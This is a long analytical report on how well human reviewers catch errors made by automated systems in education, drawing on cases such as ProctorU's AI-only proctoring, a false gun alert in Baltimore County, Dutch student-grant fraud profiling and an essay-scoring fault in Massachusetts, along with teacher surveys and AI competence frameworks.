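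Ombudsman services now warn that AI detector results are not evidence and that relying on them alone risks an unfair procedure, according to *The problem that no one can outsource to an algorithm*, an article by the consultancy CAQA. The hearing board at Washington State University was already applying that standard when it dismissed a third of its AI cases. However, a hearing board can only help students who are accused, and an instructor who sees a high detector score may instead give the essay a lower mark, as teachers did in Du and colleagues' experiment.

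### Unreviewed flags from remote exams

ProctorU monitors exams that students take at home. In its cheapest package, software watched students through their webcams and flagged behaviour such as getting up, looking away from the screen or talking. The reports went straight to instructors. The company sold this package on the condition that instructors would review the reports, according to a news article reposted by englishlibrary24 (2021).

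Instructors had access to the recordings and could dismiss any flag, but few reviewed the flagged sessions. Meazure Learning's *ProctorU to Discontinue Exam Integrity Services That Rely Exclusively on AI* reports that schools or testing bodies reviewed about 11% of flagged sessions. Inside Higher Ed instead gives the company's figure as about 10% of faculty members watching the video. The two measures differ because a few instructors could review all their flags while most reviewed none. An audit at the University of Iowa, where instructors used the rival product Proctorio, found that 14% of flagged sessions were reviewed, so the problem was not limited to one company.

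Human review mattered because many flags were easy to dismiss. *ProctorU Gets Rid of AI-Only Proctoring* (Campus Technology, 2021) reports that the proctoring software would flag a student for talking to her four-year-old and could count a barking dog as "unusual background noise". Anyone who played the recording would see that neither was cheating.

The 11% does not show what happened to students in the other sessions. Instructors may have ignored those flags, in which case innocent students came to no harm and some cheats went unpunished. Or they may have penalised students without watching the video, which in effect left the decision to the software. Jarrod Morgan, ProctorU's founder, called penalising students this way unfair, but neither he nor the Iowa audit gave a figure for how often it happened.

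In May 2021 ProctorU announced that it would stop selling monitoring by AI alone. A trained person would watch each exam live or review the recording afterwards, according to Higher Ed Dive. ProctorU also sells human monitoring, so it had a commercial reason to stress how badly AI-only monitoring worked, but the Iowa audit makes the company's figure easier to believe.

ProctorU's chief executive wrote in Times Higher Education that live monitoring is labour-intensive and that AI had looked like a lifeboat when everyone moved to remote exams at once. Institutions therefore bought the software because they were short of staff, but on the condition that staff review every flag. The EFF, a digital rights group, accuses monitoring companies of advertising how well they detect cheating and then blaming schools for any problems. The criticism seems fair, because a seller can easily set such a condition,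 and ProctorU could tell from its own records that buyers were not meeting it. Any institution with similar software could count how often staff open a flagged recording.

### The cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County

Three reviewers correctly cancelled the false gun alert at Kenwood High School. They were two senior safety officials from the school system and a school-safety specialist with the county police, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025). They had the authority to cancel the alert and did so within two minutes.

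Fifteen people received the alert with the image, five in the school system and ten in the police department, The Baltimore Banner reported. One of them, the principal, missed the alert's cancellation. Because the school day was over when she reported the alert to the school's police officer, the officer called the local precinct. The first patrol officer arrived six minutes after her report, responding to "a suspicious person with a weapon". Police drew their guns on the student, 16-year-old Taki Allen, then handcuffed and searched him.

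In under 20 minutes, a shape in a photograph that three people had already dismissed was being treated as an armed person. In the published timeline, nobody checked the alert's status between the principal's report and the first officer's arrival. Cancelling the alert closed it in the software but could not stop the police response, which went through phone calls.

The school system decided to retrain its staff, but changing the procedure might do more. If principals had been required to speak to the safety office before contacting the police, one call would have resolved the matter. Such a rule would cause a delay if a gun were real, which is a serious objection, although the safety office can call the police itself. Retraining also puts much of the responsibility on people like the principal, who had no part in the review and may well be what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

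Allen is Black, and his family and others suspected racial bias in the software. The state's inspector general for education found none, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

### Fraud checks on Dutch students

Students in the Netherlands who live away from home get about €200 a month more in grant money, and some claim it while living with their parents. From 2010 to 2023 the student finance agency, DUO, used a risk profile to decide whom to check, according to Algorithm Audit's *Kwantitatieve en kwalitatieve analyse CUB-proces*. The profile was a fixed set of rules based on three facts, and students scored higher if they were younger, attended a vocational college or lived closer to their parents.

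Investigators decided which students to check (DutchNews.nl, 2024), and they could ignore the score. According to DataGuidance, they selected about 21,500 students between 2013 and 2022. They also used their own ideas about who looked suspicious, and treated students who lived with a brother or an aunt as a possible risk, though the law entitled those students to the larger grant.

Investigators looked first at the distance to the parents' home, according to NL Times' *Dutch education agency indirectly discriminated against students with diverse background* (2024). Distance therefore seems to have counted twice, in the score and in the investigator's choice. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study made a similar mistake by treating the AI's reading of an X-ray as independent of their own.

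Students with a migration background tend to live closer to their parents, so these criteria selected them more often. The accounting firm PwC, which investigated for the education minister, concluded that the checks had indirectly discriminated against them. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports later figures from Statistics Netherlands showing that students of non-European descent had received more visits than others even when their risk score was low. The score is unlikely to explain much of a difference among low-scoring students, so the investigators' choices probably made the disparity worse. They may not have intended this, since choosing students by their living arrangements can also select them by background.

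The Dutch data protection authority found that the criteria rested on "experience and common sense" without objective justification. It also found that DUO had failed to evaluate how the algorithm worked, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024). Algorithm Audit judged the profile effective against misuse of the grant, but an effective profile can still send inspectors disproportionately to one group.

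The minister halted the algorithm and, in March 2024, apologised. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) calls for strict regulation of algorithmic risk profiling. Regulation would address the risk score, but investigators who kept selecting students by hand could still apply the same assumptions.

### Three points where a correction can fail

In the first section's notation, *c* is the share of the algorithm's errors that a reviewer corrects. These cases suggest splitting it into three parts:

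*c* = *s* × *r* × *t*.

Here *s* is the share of errors that a reviewer looks at, *r* is the share of those errors that the reviewer recognises, and *t* is the share of recognised errors that the reviewer can correct before they do harm. Even if the three are as high as 90%, 80% and 70%, review corrects only about half of the errors (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5).

| Case | Main weak point | What went wrong |
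| --- | --- | --- |
| England, 2020 | *s* | Hardly anyone checked individual grades before results day |
| Australian Catholic University | *r* and *t* | Staff often had only the detector's report, and some students waited months |
| ProctorU's customers | *s* | Instructors reviewed about one flagged session in nine |
| Baltimore County | *t* | The principal and police acted on an alert that reviewers had cancelled |
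| DUO | *r* | Investigators shared the assumptions built into the score |

Experiments on error-catching mostly measure *r*, the share of errors reviewers catch among those they see, because the researchers show reviewers every error. Training is also mainly meant to improve *r*, so it can do little when *s* is low and few errors reach a reviewer. At ProctorU, where *s* was 11%, training that raised *r* from 60% to 90% would raise *c*, the share of all errors caught, only from about 7% to 10%.

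These cases probably understate how often a reviewer reads a file attentively and still agrees with a wrong score. Journalists can find out that nobody opened a recording or that police ignored a cancellation. An attentive but mistaken review is harder to detect, because the file looks properly reviewed and the student may never learn that there was anything to contest.

### A scoring error in Massachusetts

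In July 2025 a teacher in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed that some pupils' scores on the state test did not fit their essays. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, an assistant superintendent, reread three of the essays. She found one score off by one point and another off by two. The third essay had scored zero out of seven, and she gave it a six.

A computer gives the first score to essays in grades 3 to 8, and people reread 10% of them, according to Massachusetts DESE's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System* (2025). The state sends districts preliminary results and gives them time to report problems. After Lowell reported problems, the testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and rescored the affected essays by early August. A technical fault had affected about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, in 145 districts, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*.

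The teacher had three advantages that reviewers in the other cases lacked: she could compare the scores with the essays, the results were still preliminary, and her report reached people who could change them. She provided human oversight although nobody had asked her to approve anything, as a formal "human in the loop" would have been asked to do.

It is less reassuring that the state needed her. If the fault and the 10% sample were both random, the sample should have included about 140 of the faulty essays. That is only about 0.2% of the essays that people reread, too few to noticeably change the average agreement rate. A check for the largest gaps between human and computer scores would have been much more likely to catch the fault, because a zero that should be a six stands out. The fault may also have arisen after the rereading, in which case only someone looking at the final scores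 could have found it.

Complaints also tend to miss scores that are too high, as they do in Texas. But Cognia re-examined random batches from elsewhere as well as the three essays from Lowell, which could reveal errors in either direction, including in districts where no teacher had complained.

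## What teachers and students say and do: surveys, interviews and usage records

Case reports cannot show how many teachers mark with AI or how carefully they check its marks. Survey estimates of the share who use it range from 4% to 45%. There is almost no survey data on checking, because none of the large surveys reports how often teachers check an AI's marks before using them.

### How many teachers mark with AI

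The most recent representative figures for US teachers come from Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026). The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, covers many countries in *Teaching for today's world*, which uses TALIS, its 2024 international survey of teachers. Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee (2025), in *Hand in Hand*, surveyed US teachers and students for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group. THE Journal's *80% of Teachers Are Using AI Tools in the Classroom* (2026) reports a poll by TPT, an online marketplace for teaching materials, whose users may not be typical teachers.

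| Survey | Period | Who answered | Share using AI to mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ipsos | April–May 2026 | 545 US school teachers | 9% (15% of the 62% who use AI) |
| OECD | 2024 | Lower-secondary teachers, OECD average | about 9% (26% of the third who use AI) |
| Laird and colleagues | 2024–25 school year | 806 US middle- and high-school teachers | 45% |
| THE Journal | 2026 | 11,500 educators worldwide | 4% |

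The 45% is hard to reconcile with the other results. Laird and colleagues gave teachers a list of ways to use AI in class and asked which had happened in theirs. About a quarter of the teachers said that AI had appeared automatically in a tool they already had, so some were probably counting software that marks quizzes. The Ipsos survey also included teachers of young children, who have fewer essays to mark. The label "AI tool" can be very loose, and an earlier survey described in CSBA's *Teachers slow to embrace AI* applied it to Google Classroom. For marking essays with a chatbot, a figure nearer 9% seems more likely.

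That share has probably grown in the countries TALIS covered. In the United States, the proportion of teachers using AI for any purpose rose from 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025, according to Education Week (2026). But marking is still one of the less common uses. In the single district described in American Institutes for Research's *Teaching With AI* (2026), 94% of educators used AI, but mostly for planning lessons, adapting materials, administration and writing to parents.

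More teachers may let AI influence a grade through a detector than through marking software. In the Ipsos survey, 26% of teachers who had used AI detection software relied on it at least a little when grading. That is about 15% of all teachers surveyed, compared with the 9% who used AI for grading or written feedback. Most of them relied on it only "a little", but Du and colleagues' experiment suggests that a high detection score can lower a mark a lot. A school that asked its staff only about AI marking would miss the influence of detectors on grades.

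### Training and guidance on checking

In autumn 2025, 50% of US teachers had received some training on AI, up 8 points, according to a survey of 693 educators reported in *Teacher AI Training Is Rising Fast* (Langreo, 2025). In TALIS, 29% of teachers wanted more training on AI, a higher share than for any other topic (OECD, 2025).

In Laird and colleagues' survey, only 17% of teachers said their training had explained how to monitor AI systems, for example by reviewing grades the AI had assigned. Since 45% reported AI grading tools in class, at least 28% had the tools without that training. Teachers most wanted training on three other topics: how to use AI effectively, how to detect AI-written work and what to do about students they suspected of submitting it.

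The research institute RAND found that nearly 67% of low-poverty districts had trained their teachers on AI, compared with 39% of high-poverty districts (reported in Education Week, 2025).

Few teachers have clear instructions either. Ash and Senseman's *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* reports a Gallup survey of 2,069 US public-school teachers from February and March 2026. In the survey, 58% had no guidance, even informal, on using AI for grading and feedback. Of those with guidance, 36% said it encouraged AI grading, 10% said it discouraged the practice and the rest said it did neither. Most US teachers who grade with AI therefore probably decide for themselves how much checking is enough.

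### What university staff hand over to Claude

Usage records show what people did, which they may not remember or admit in a survey. In August 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, published an analysis of about 74,000 conversations that university educators had with Claude that May and June. An automated tool sorted the conversations by task and by whether the person worked with Claude or gave it the whole job. About 7% were about assessing students. In the category that covers grading and keeping student records, Anthropic judged that educators mostly handed the work over to Claude in 48.9% of conversations. Only managing finances and fundraising had a higher share.

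Anthropic called the figure concerning, partly because 22 Northeastern University faculty members who were early users of AI had rated grading as the task AI did worst. It described a disconnect between what educators attempt with AI and what they consider appropriate. But the two results come from different people, and the professors who used Claude for grading may have had a higher opinion of AI grading than the 22 at Northeastern did.

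Even when Claude does all the marking in a conversation, someone may still check the marks elsewhere. One Northeastern professor asked a language model to grade papers as an experiment and rejected the results. In Anthropic's records, such an experiment would look the same as full delegation. A professor who discussed the wording of a comment with Claude would count as collaborating, even if she had never read the essay. Anthropic's *AI fluency index*, a later study of general users, acknowledges that much of what skilled users do happens outside the chat, where the company cannot easily track it.

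The sample is also narrow. Anthropic's filter kept only about 1.5% of conversations from university email addresses and left out school teachers. Claude has improved a lot since mid-2025, so professors may now give it more of their marking, and perhaps this is more justified than it was then.

### The pilot in Washington State

*Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* describes a pilot in which 19 teachers tried an AI marking tool that produced scores and written comments. Students in 33 classrooms submitted 936 pieces of work. Of the 13 teachers who returned a survey, 57% found the comments clear and usable, 24% found them vague or unhelpful, and 18% found them wrong or misleading.

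Teachers trusted the scores less than the comments. A marine biology teacher set an assessment out of 10, and the tool marked some students out of 20. The same teacher thought the comments were fairly accurate but the scores were inconsistent. Another teacher found that the tool took off points for things not in the marking criteria.

Some of these errors are easy to notice. A score of 7 that should have been an 8 is much harder to spot, so the complaints are weak evidence of how well these teachers would catch ordinary mistakes. Over 60% of the teachers also used marking criteria that the AI had drafted, and none made major changes to them. A teacher who checks the AI's score against criteria the AI wrote may miss a fault that affects both.

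According to the platform's logs, the AI typically scored 92.2% of the submitted work. This is compatible with the teachers' distrust, because students could start the AI marking themselves and teachers still decided the final grades. The study does not report how often those grades differed from the AI's, which would show whether teachers acted on their distrust. The participants were paid volunteers, and several of the researchers worked for the tool's developer. According to *AI as a Teaching Partner*, 57% of the teachers in the wider pilot had never used AI for assessment.

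### Overseeing a marker instead of marking

In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, 12 people with marking experience had 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had marked 82 answers in programming or psychology. Most tried to mark every answer again, though they had under 15 seconds for each. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and some felt useless, bored or biased by the AI's marks.

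One participant said the answers were laid out like an ordinary exam, so they fell back on old habits. Another thought it would have been easier to act as an overseer with more information about the AI.

Both explanations make sense, because overseeing an AI's marking is a different job from marking. An overseer has to work out where the AI is likely to be wrong, which errors would do the most harm, and how many answers to read before accepting the rest. Someone who has marked for years can judge an answer well without knowing which answers a particular model tends to mark wrongly.

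After the exercise, participants suggested checking answers with zero or full marks, unusual answers, and answers from students whom the AI had failed. Some also favoured the answers that were easiest or most fun to check, which is a poor way to find errors. One participant had looked for undeserved full marks because it seemed efficient, but felt bad about taking points away. Another had looked for students whom the AI had wrongly failed, and enjoyed the task more. Overseers who choose the more pleasant task will tend to raise marks that are too low but leave marks that are too high.

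The groups then designed screens for the job. They sorted answers by type or by the AI's confidence, and some added reminders to stop after a certain time. Two groups left out the accept and reject buttons for individual answers and kept only a button to finish the task. This would discourage people from marking everything again, but they would no longer approve each answer separately. Even if a university required a human in the loop, one person could approve 82 answers with a single button, without having read most of them.

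The researchers did not measure how many errors participants caught, and none of the participants had regularly used AI for marking. With practice, people may stop re-marking everything. That could make them better overseers, or it could make them faster without improving their oversight, a risk Jisc also saw in its pilots.

### What students think of AI marks

There is little direct evidence of what students want, and some of it is second-hand. A science teacher in the Washington pilot asked a class whether the AI could grade all their work, and everyone said no. They wanted the teacher to see their jokes and emotions, and feared that the AI would mark from a checklist. But they liked the idea of using it to check their work before handing it in. Students in an English class liked the prospect of quick grades and feedback, since their teacher usually took two or three weeks. These students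 might be happiest using the AI for drafts and getting the final mark from the teacher.

Laird and colleagues asked 1,030 high-school students about AI in class. Of these, 49% agreed that a teacher who uses AI is not really doing the job, and 50% felt less connected to their teacher when the class used AI. Yet 38% would rather work with AI than with a teacher when they don't understand something. None of these questions is specifically about marking, and a student might object to lessons written by AI but not mind an AI-marked quiz.

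Some university students have objected strongly to professors' use of AI, and one demanded her tuition back over it, according to Axios' *Educators are turning to AI, even for grading* (2025). In Heinrich and colleagues' political science classes, however, students rarely asked for a human re-mark, though a re-mark could have lowered their score as well as raised it.

Stanford education researcher Victor Lee, cited in *How AI Could Help or Hurt Student Testing* (Peetz Stephens, 2026), argues that feedback also shows a student that the teacher paid attention. AI can make that signal unreliable. One English teacher in the Washington pilot gave the tool's feedback to a chatbot and asked for one paragraph "in teacher voice". The study presents this as a way to personalise feedback, but a student would reasonably take such a paragraph as a sign that the teacher had read the essay closely, whether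 or not that was true.

### Stated distrust and actual checking

Teachers who distrust AI marks may not check them carefully. Greek teachers rated an AI's ability below a colleague's, yet corrected its harsh mark less than the colleague's. A teacher can doubt AI marking in general without noticing an error in a particular script. With 30 essays to return by Friday, a teacher may have a low opinion of the software and still approve a mark that looks plausible.

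Surveys also count only the failures that teachers noticed. In a survey by Laird and colleagues, 23% of teachers said that in the past year an AI system had not worked as described, had treated students unfairly or had damaged the community's trust in the school. The figure was 10% for teachers who used AI in few ways or none and 38% for those who used it in many. Teachers who use AI in more ways may run into more failures or be better at recognising them.

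Even simpler self-reports vary a lot. In a Gallup survey quoted by Anthropic, teachers said AI saved them an average of 5.9 hours a week. In the Ipsos survey, only 8% of AI users said it saved them more than five hours, and 43% said it saved less than one hour or nothing. The Gallup average seems to cover only weekly users, which would explain some of the difference. Ash's *Three in 10 Teachers Use AI Weekly, Saving Six Weeks a Year* reports that about a third of teachers use AI weekly. Opinions of quality differ too. The Northeastern faculty rated grading as AI's weakest use, but KTVZ reported that 57% of the school teachers who used AI told Gallup it improved their grading and feedback.

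The usage records don't settle these disagreements, because the 7% in Anthropic's study is a share of conversations, while the 9% in the Ipsos survey is a share of teachers. One professor could mark 100 essays in one conversation or in 100 separate ones. The records from Claude and from the Washington pilot also show that an AI produced a mark, but not what the teacher did with it.

Schools could learn more if marking platforms stored the AI's mark, the teacher's final mark and how long the teacher had the essay open. If an expert also judged a sample of the essays, as in the University of Michigan trial, schools could see whether the teachers who say they distrust AI marks are the ones who correct the wrong marks.

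## The competences that are supposed to stay human

Teachers who reliably correct an algorithm's wrong marks must have some ability that other teachers lack. Guidelines often call it critical thinking, and list it with empathy and creativity among the abilities that AI should leave intact. These labels are vague, and the main frameworks seldom explain why an ability should stay with people. That reason determines which abilities belong on the list and what evidence could justify removing them.

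### What the frameworks list

The most detailed list is for school pupils and appears in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (OECD / European Union, 2026), better known as the AILit Framework. The OECD and the European Commission released a draft in May 2025 and the final version on 18 June 2026. Each of its 19 competences combines knowledge about AI with some of seven skills, which include critical thinking and creativity, and some of six attitudes, which include empathy.

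UNESCO, the UN's education agency, published two AI competency frameworks in 2024. The one for teachers has 15 competencies under five headings (GCED Clearinghouse, *AI competency framework for teachers*). Miao and Shiohira wrote the one for students (*AI Competency Framework for Students*, 2024). The OECD's *Digital Education Outlook 2026* (2026) reviews research on generative AI and also makes recommendations. *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues, 2026) reports what researchers from several disciplines concluded at a workshop in Germany.

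| Source | What it names |
| --- | --- |
| AILit Framework | Skills: critical thinking, creativity, problem solving, computational thinking, collaboration, communication, self and social awareness. Attitudes: reflective, responsible, curious, innovative, adaptable, empathetic |
| UNESCO, for teachers | Human-centred mindset, ethics of AI, AI foundations and applications, AI pedagogy, AI for professional learning |
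| UNESCO, for students | Students as "responsible users and co-creators of AI" |
| OECD | "independent thinking and foundational skills across subjects" |
| Viberg and colleagues | Critical thinking, self-directed learning, creative problem-solving, strategic decision-making |

Critical thinking, empathy and creativity are less prominent in the competence frameworks than their reputation suggests. In the online version of the AILit Framework, each applies to only three of the 19 competences, while "responsible" applies to 13. None of UNESCO's five headings for teachers mentions them. Under UNESCO's "human-centred mindset" heading, teachers progress from human agency to human accountability and then to social responsibility, according to slides by the framework's lead author, Miao (2026). Those terms concern who decides and who answers for the decision, not what that person is good at.

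### Critical thinking, empathy and creativity defined

The philosopher Robert Ennis defined critical thinking as reasonable, reflective thinking about what to believe or do. Suppose that marking software takes two marks off a history essay because the claim that reparations ruined the German economy is "unsupported". A teacher deciding whether to restore the marks thinks critically when she finds the figures the student quotes in the next paragraph and judges whether they support the claim. She needs her knowledge of the period to do this, but she could know that historians disagree about the claim, or doubt the comment because it came from software, without ever checking the student's evidence.

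General scepticism raises both the share of errors people correct (*c*) and the share of correct outputs they wrongly change (*w*), whereas better critical thinking should raise only *c*. Puppart and Aru's text for Estonian pupils seems to have produced mostly scepticism.

Empathy is the ability to understand what another person feels and to feel something in response, without confusing their feelings with your own. Psychologists call the understanding cognitive empathy and the feeling affective empathy. Expressing empathy is a separate act, so a shy teacher may feel a great deal for a student without showing it. A tired teacher can also write "I can see how hard you worked on this" and feel nothing.

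Some marking decisions call for empathy. If a pupil who had almost given up writing hands in a long essay, and software correctly lists its 14 mistakes, his teacher still has to decide how many to mention, which depends on how he will take it. Understanding him may be enough for this decision, though a teacher who also feels for him is probably more likely to notice that there is a decision to make. A claim that AI lacks empathy could mean that it doesn't understand the pupil, doesn't feel for him or doesn't express empathy, and a written comment shows only what is expressed.

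Psychologists usually count an idea as creative if it is new and suited to its purpose. Suppose half a physics class still believes, after two lessons, that heavy objects always fall faster, and the teacher needs another way to explain why they don't. Teaching the lesson in rhyme would be new but probably useless. She might lay a sheet of paper on top of a book and drop them together, so that the book shields the paper from the air and both land at once. Physics teachers have used this demonstration for years, but if she works it out for herself, it is creative in the sense that matters in most classrooms. People who ask whether AI can be original usually have a stricter standard in mind, such as producing ideas that are new to everyone.

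The AILit Framework uses the words more narrowly. In slides on the 2025 draft, Kivinen (2025) describes critical thinking as evaluating AI-generated content, and creativity as collaborating with AI to create and refine ideas. Taken literally, this description of creativity would exclude a pupil who writes a poem without AI. In *Your AILit Framework is Here!*, Rostan (2026) explains "empathetic" as examining AI's impact through other people's perspectives. A pupil could do that well in a debate about facial recognition and still be bad at comforting a friend. These are reasonable aims for lessons about AI, but meeting them is not enough to protect critical thinking, creativity or empathy in general.

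### The teacher's competence or the student's

A school also has to decide whose abilities it is protecting. Shen (2025), in *Bidirectional Human–AI Alignment in Education for Trustworthy Learning Environments*, argues that teachers and students both need the skills to interpret, critique and guide AI. But Viberg and colleagues note that tutoring software can help students while reducing teachers' agency, if the teachers have no part in how it works.

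The table shows how some illustrative arrangements would probably affect the practice each side gets. Less practice does not necessarily mean that the ability declines.

| Arrangement | Teacher's practice | Student's practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI marks essays that students write alone | Less judging of essays | Unchanged |
| Students draft essays with AI, and the teacher marks them by hand | Unchanged | Less writing |
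| Software chooses each pupil's exercises and gives hints | Less diagnosis of what pupils misunderstand | Possibly more problem solving |
| The teacher notes a judgement, and AI drafts the detailed comments | Judging continues, but less explaining | Unchanged |

Rules about "protecting human skills" could cover students' skills but miss teachers', or the reverse. A ban on students' use of chatbots, for example, does nothing for a teacher who has stopped reading essays. Good results for students also don't show whether teachers are keeping or improving their own skills. The OECD cites evidence that students' pass rates rose by 9 percentage points when inexperienced tutors had AI support. That is a large benefit, but it doesn't show whether the tutors became better at tutoring or just passed on better suggestions.

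A trade between the two is sometimes worthwhile. If AI writes the feedback, a teacher can spend the time helping students to use it. Viberg and colleagues give this as an example of how automation could increase human agency even without a person overseeing every task. The teacher would get less practice in writing comments and more in talking to students about their work. Whether she loses anything important depends on why her skill in writing comments mattered.

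### Three reasons for naming a competence

A competence may be meant to stay human because people are better at it than machines, because human oversight depends on it, or because it is worth having regardless of what machines can do. Frameworks often mix these reasons, although they support different lists of competences.

| Reason | What it supports best | Evidence it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
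| People do it better | Whatever current AI does badly | Tests of people and current AI on the same task |
| Oversight depends on it | Subject knowledge, critical thinking, knowing the software's usual errors, readiness to override | Whether reviewers who have more of it correct more errors and spoil fewer right outputs |
| It is worth having anyway | Independent thinking, creativity, friendship, reading, music | Arguments about what education is for, and studies of what people gain from it |

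#### That people do it better

The World Economic Forum (2025) relies on this reason when it lists empathy, judgement, ethical reasoning and collaboration as skills that AI can't replicate. The AILit Framework presents much the same idea to pupils as a fact. It states that AI "lacks emotions, ethical reasoning, critical thinking, context and originality", and that it simulates these things in its outputs.

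That addition makes the claim very hard to test. If an AI found the flaw in a history essay that every teacher had missed, someone could still reply that it had only simulated critical thinking. The reply may be correct as philosophy, but it doesn't help a school choose who should mark the essay, because the school needs to know who finds the flaws. The four works the framework cites for the statement date from 2016 to 2023, so they are also poor evidence of what current models do badly. A list based on this reason needs revising whenever the models improve, and it could get shorter each time.

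Some statements about duty sound like claims about ability. The OECD, for example, calls motivation, relationships and social-emotional learning "inherently human responsibilities". A teacher can be responsible for motivating a class even if an app does it better, so test scores would neither support nor refute the OECD's statement.

#### That oversight depends on it

Viberg and colleagues report a consensus that overseeing AI takes several kinds of expertise, including knowledge of teaching, the technology and the subject. They also say that AI competence includes knowing when to trust, challenge or override an output.

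Creativity contributes little to reviewing marks, and a reviewer who can invent a justification for a wrong mark may even be worse than an unimaginative one. Empathy has no place in deciding whether an exam script deserves 38 or 40, but a panel needs it when a student explains that she had a fever on the day of the exam. The competences a person needs depend on which decision they oversee, so a single list for "human oversight" will be wrong for some decisions.

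The evidence for this reason is thin. In the Greek experiment, teachers with higher degrees did not appear less affected by the AI label, but a degree is a crude measure of a reviewer's ability. A better study would test teachers' subject knowledge and critical thinking separately, then give them correct and incorrect AI marks to review. If neither ability predicted *c* or *w*, oversight would be a bad reason to teach either.

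The OECD warns that extensive use of AI for marking, feedback or lesson planning could erode teachers' professional skills. The strongest reason to preserve their marking skill is that they need it to check the software. Few people value the ability to mark 30 essays for its own sake, so if the software one day needed no checking, much of the case for maintaining that ability would disappear. Teachers would still need to understand their pupils' work well enough to teach them.

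#### That it is worth having anyway

The OECD treats independent thinking somewhat like playing the piano, which people still learn although recordings are better than most of them will ever be. It recommends that schools develop valued knowledge and skills first without generative AI, then with AI made for education, and only then with general-purpose tools. Shen likewise describes nurturing critical thinking, creativity and collaboration as part of what schools are for, and wants schools to judge AI by what it contributes to those aims.

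This reason is the most durable of the three because it does not depend on how good AI is. But it also supports teaching Latin, drawing, carpentry and long division, which are all worth having, and a school can't teach everything. Someone who uses this reason has to argue that creativity deserves the teaching time more than the alternatives do, and comparing people with machines won't help them do that.

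This reason also justifies keeping less of the teacher's work human than people sometimes assume. If writing essays is good for pupils, they should write them, but it doesn't follow that a teacher must mark every one. Evidence on whether using AI weakens an ability matters a lot here and for oversight. It matters much less under the first reason, since if people keep an ability only because they outperform machines at it, they can let it fade once they no longer do.

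### Broad labels and what pupils actually do

"Critical thinking" is so broad that two schools could both claim to teach it and teach entirely different things. The AILit Framework uses the term for checking whether a restaurant recommendation is out of date, explaining how biased data produces unfair results, and weighing the ethics of a climate model. The framework's online version lists creativity as the only skill for the competence of using AI to explore new perspectives, while the PDF lists critical thinking, problem solving, and self and social awareness. The PDF's list is probably a copying error, because the same skills appear under another competence, but it is plausible enough that a reader could easily miss the mistake.

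Viberg and colleagues see a risk of confusing broad educational goals with competences specific to AI, and ask anyone who names such skills to explain how and why they matter in this context. They acknowledge that their own four competences are not universally accepted as core AI competences.

The AILit Framework is a more practical response. After consulting more than 2,000 people, its developers added expectations at basic, intermediate and advanced levels, according to Rowe (2026), in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*. For evaluating AI outputs, a beginner understands why they need checking, an intermediate pupil checks them against trusted sources, and an advanced pupil justifies a decision to accept, revise or reject them. A teacher can observe all of this. These levels work well for that competence, but they make the broad label almost unnecessary, since a parent learns more from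 "can check an AI's answer against a trusted source" than from "critical thinker".

Empathy gets less of this treatment. The closest the framework comes to empathy between two people is an exercise in which pupils classify problems, including comforting a friend, and discuss whether AI could help. The discussion is a good one, but it gives pupils little practice in empathy.

### Whether critical thinking transfers between subjects

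A more serious objection is that there may be no general thinking ability to protect. John McPeck argued in 1981 that thinking is always about something, so thinking well about history is a different ability from thinking well about chemistry. The psychologist Daniel Willingham later made a related argument from research on memory and problem solving. A pupil can learn the rule "consider other explanations", but she can't follow it in a subject where she doesn't know any other explanations.

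Ennis argued that some principles, such as asking whether a source has a motive to mislead, apply in many subjects, even though using them takes knowledge of the subject. Philip Abrami and colleagues pooled studies of critical-thinking teaching in 2008 and found the largest gains where courses taught general principles explicitly and also applied them to subject matter, and the smallest where pupils had to pick up the principles from the subject alone. These results fit Ennis's view better than McPeck's. But a higher score on a critical-thinking test at the end of a course doesn't show that a pupil will use the same principles in another subject a year later.

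For oversight, it is safest to assume that skill at spotting errors in one subject transfers weakly to others. A history teacher who quickly spots a circular argument in an essay may miss a circular explanation in physics because she can't tell what it assumes. If a school finds that she catches most errors in AI-marked history essays, it still knows little about how she would do with laboratory reports and should test that separately.

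The AILit Framework's classroom examples address this problem more directly than its list of skills does. In the examples, pupils compare an AI's solution to a maths problem with the method their teacher taught, or check AI accounts of a historical event against primary and secondary sources. Rowe reports that the teachers and others consulted wanted material to use across existing subjects rather than an additional subject. Abrami's results suggest that teaching within existing subjects will work best if the teacher also states the general principle and points out where else it applies.

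More data may come from PISA 2029, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds. According to Rostan, the framework feeds into its assessment of media and AI literacy. If the same pupils evaluate AI outputs well in several subjects, they may have a general skill, or they may know more about all of those subjects.

### Subject knowledge and the nerve to disagree

Subject knowledge is only partly on the lists, though it ought to be there if critical thinking depends so much on it. The AILit Framework's four knowledge categories are all about AI, such as its limitations and its role in society, and none of the seven skills is knowledge of a subject. But the introduction to one group of competences says people should concentrate on "judgement, creativity, relationship building and domain expertise". Viberg and colleagues include content expertise in oversight, and the OECD recommends foundational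 skills across subjects.

The frameworks therefore don't dismiss subject knowledge, and a document about AI literacy can reasonably leave the periodic table to the chemistry curriculum. But schools could misuse the lists. A head teacher who reads that critical thinking is the human contribution might cut chemistry hours to make room for it. Pupils might then know that they should question an AI's answer about acids, but not know enough chemistry to do so.

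The courage to disagree is harder to find. A new teacher, for example, might notice that the marking software her head of department chose is harsh on pupils writing in a second language. She has the knowledge and critical thinking to identify the fault, but she may still say nothing.

The AILit Framework gives pupils some practice in disagreeing. In one exercise, they pick a corner of the room to show whether they think a task suits AI or a human, defend their choice, and switch if a classmate convinces them. They also discuss when a person should override a self-driving car. Rowe adds that declining to use AI can be a responsible choice. But a pupil who declines to use a chatbot for her homework isn't overruling anybody, and arguing with a classmate is much easier than telling a superior that an expensive purchase doesn't work.

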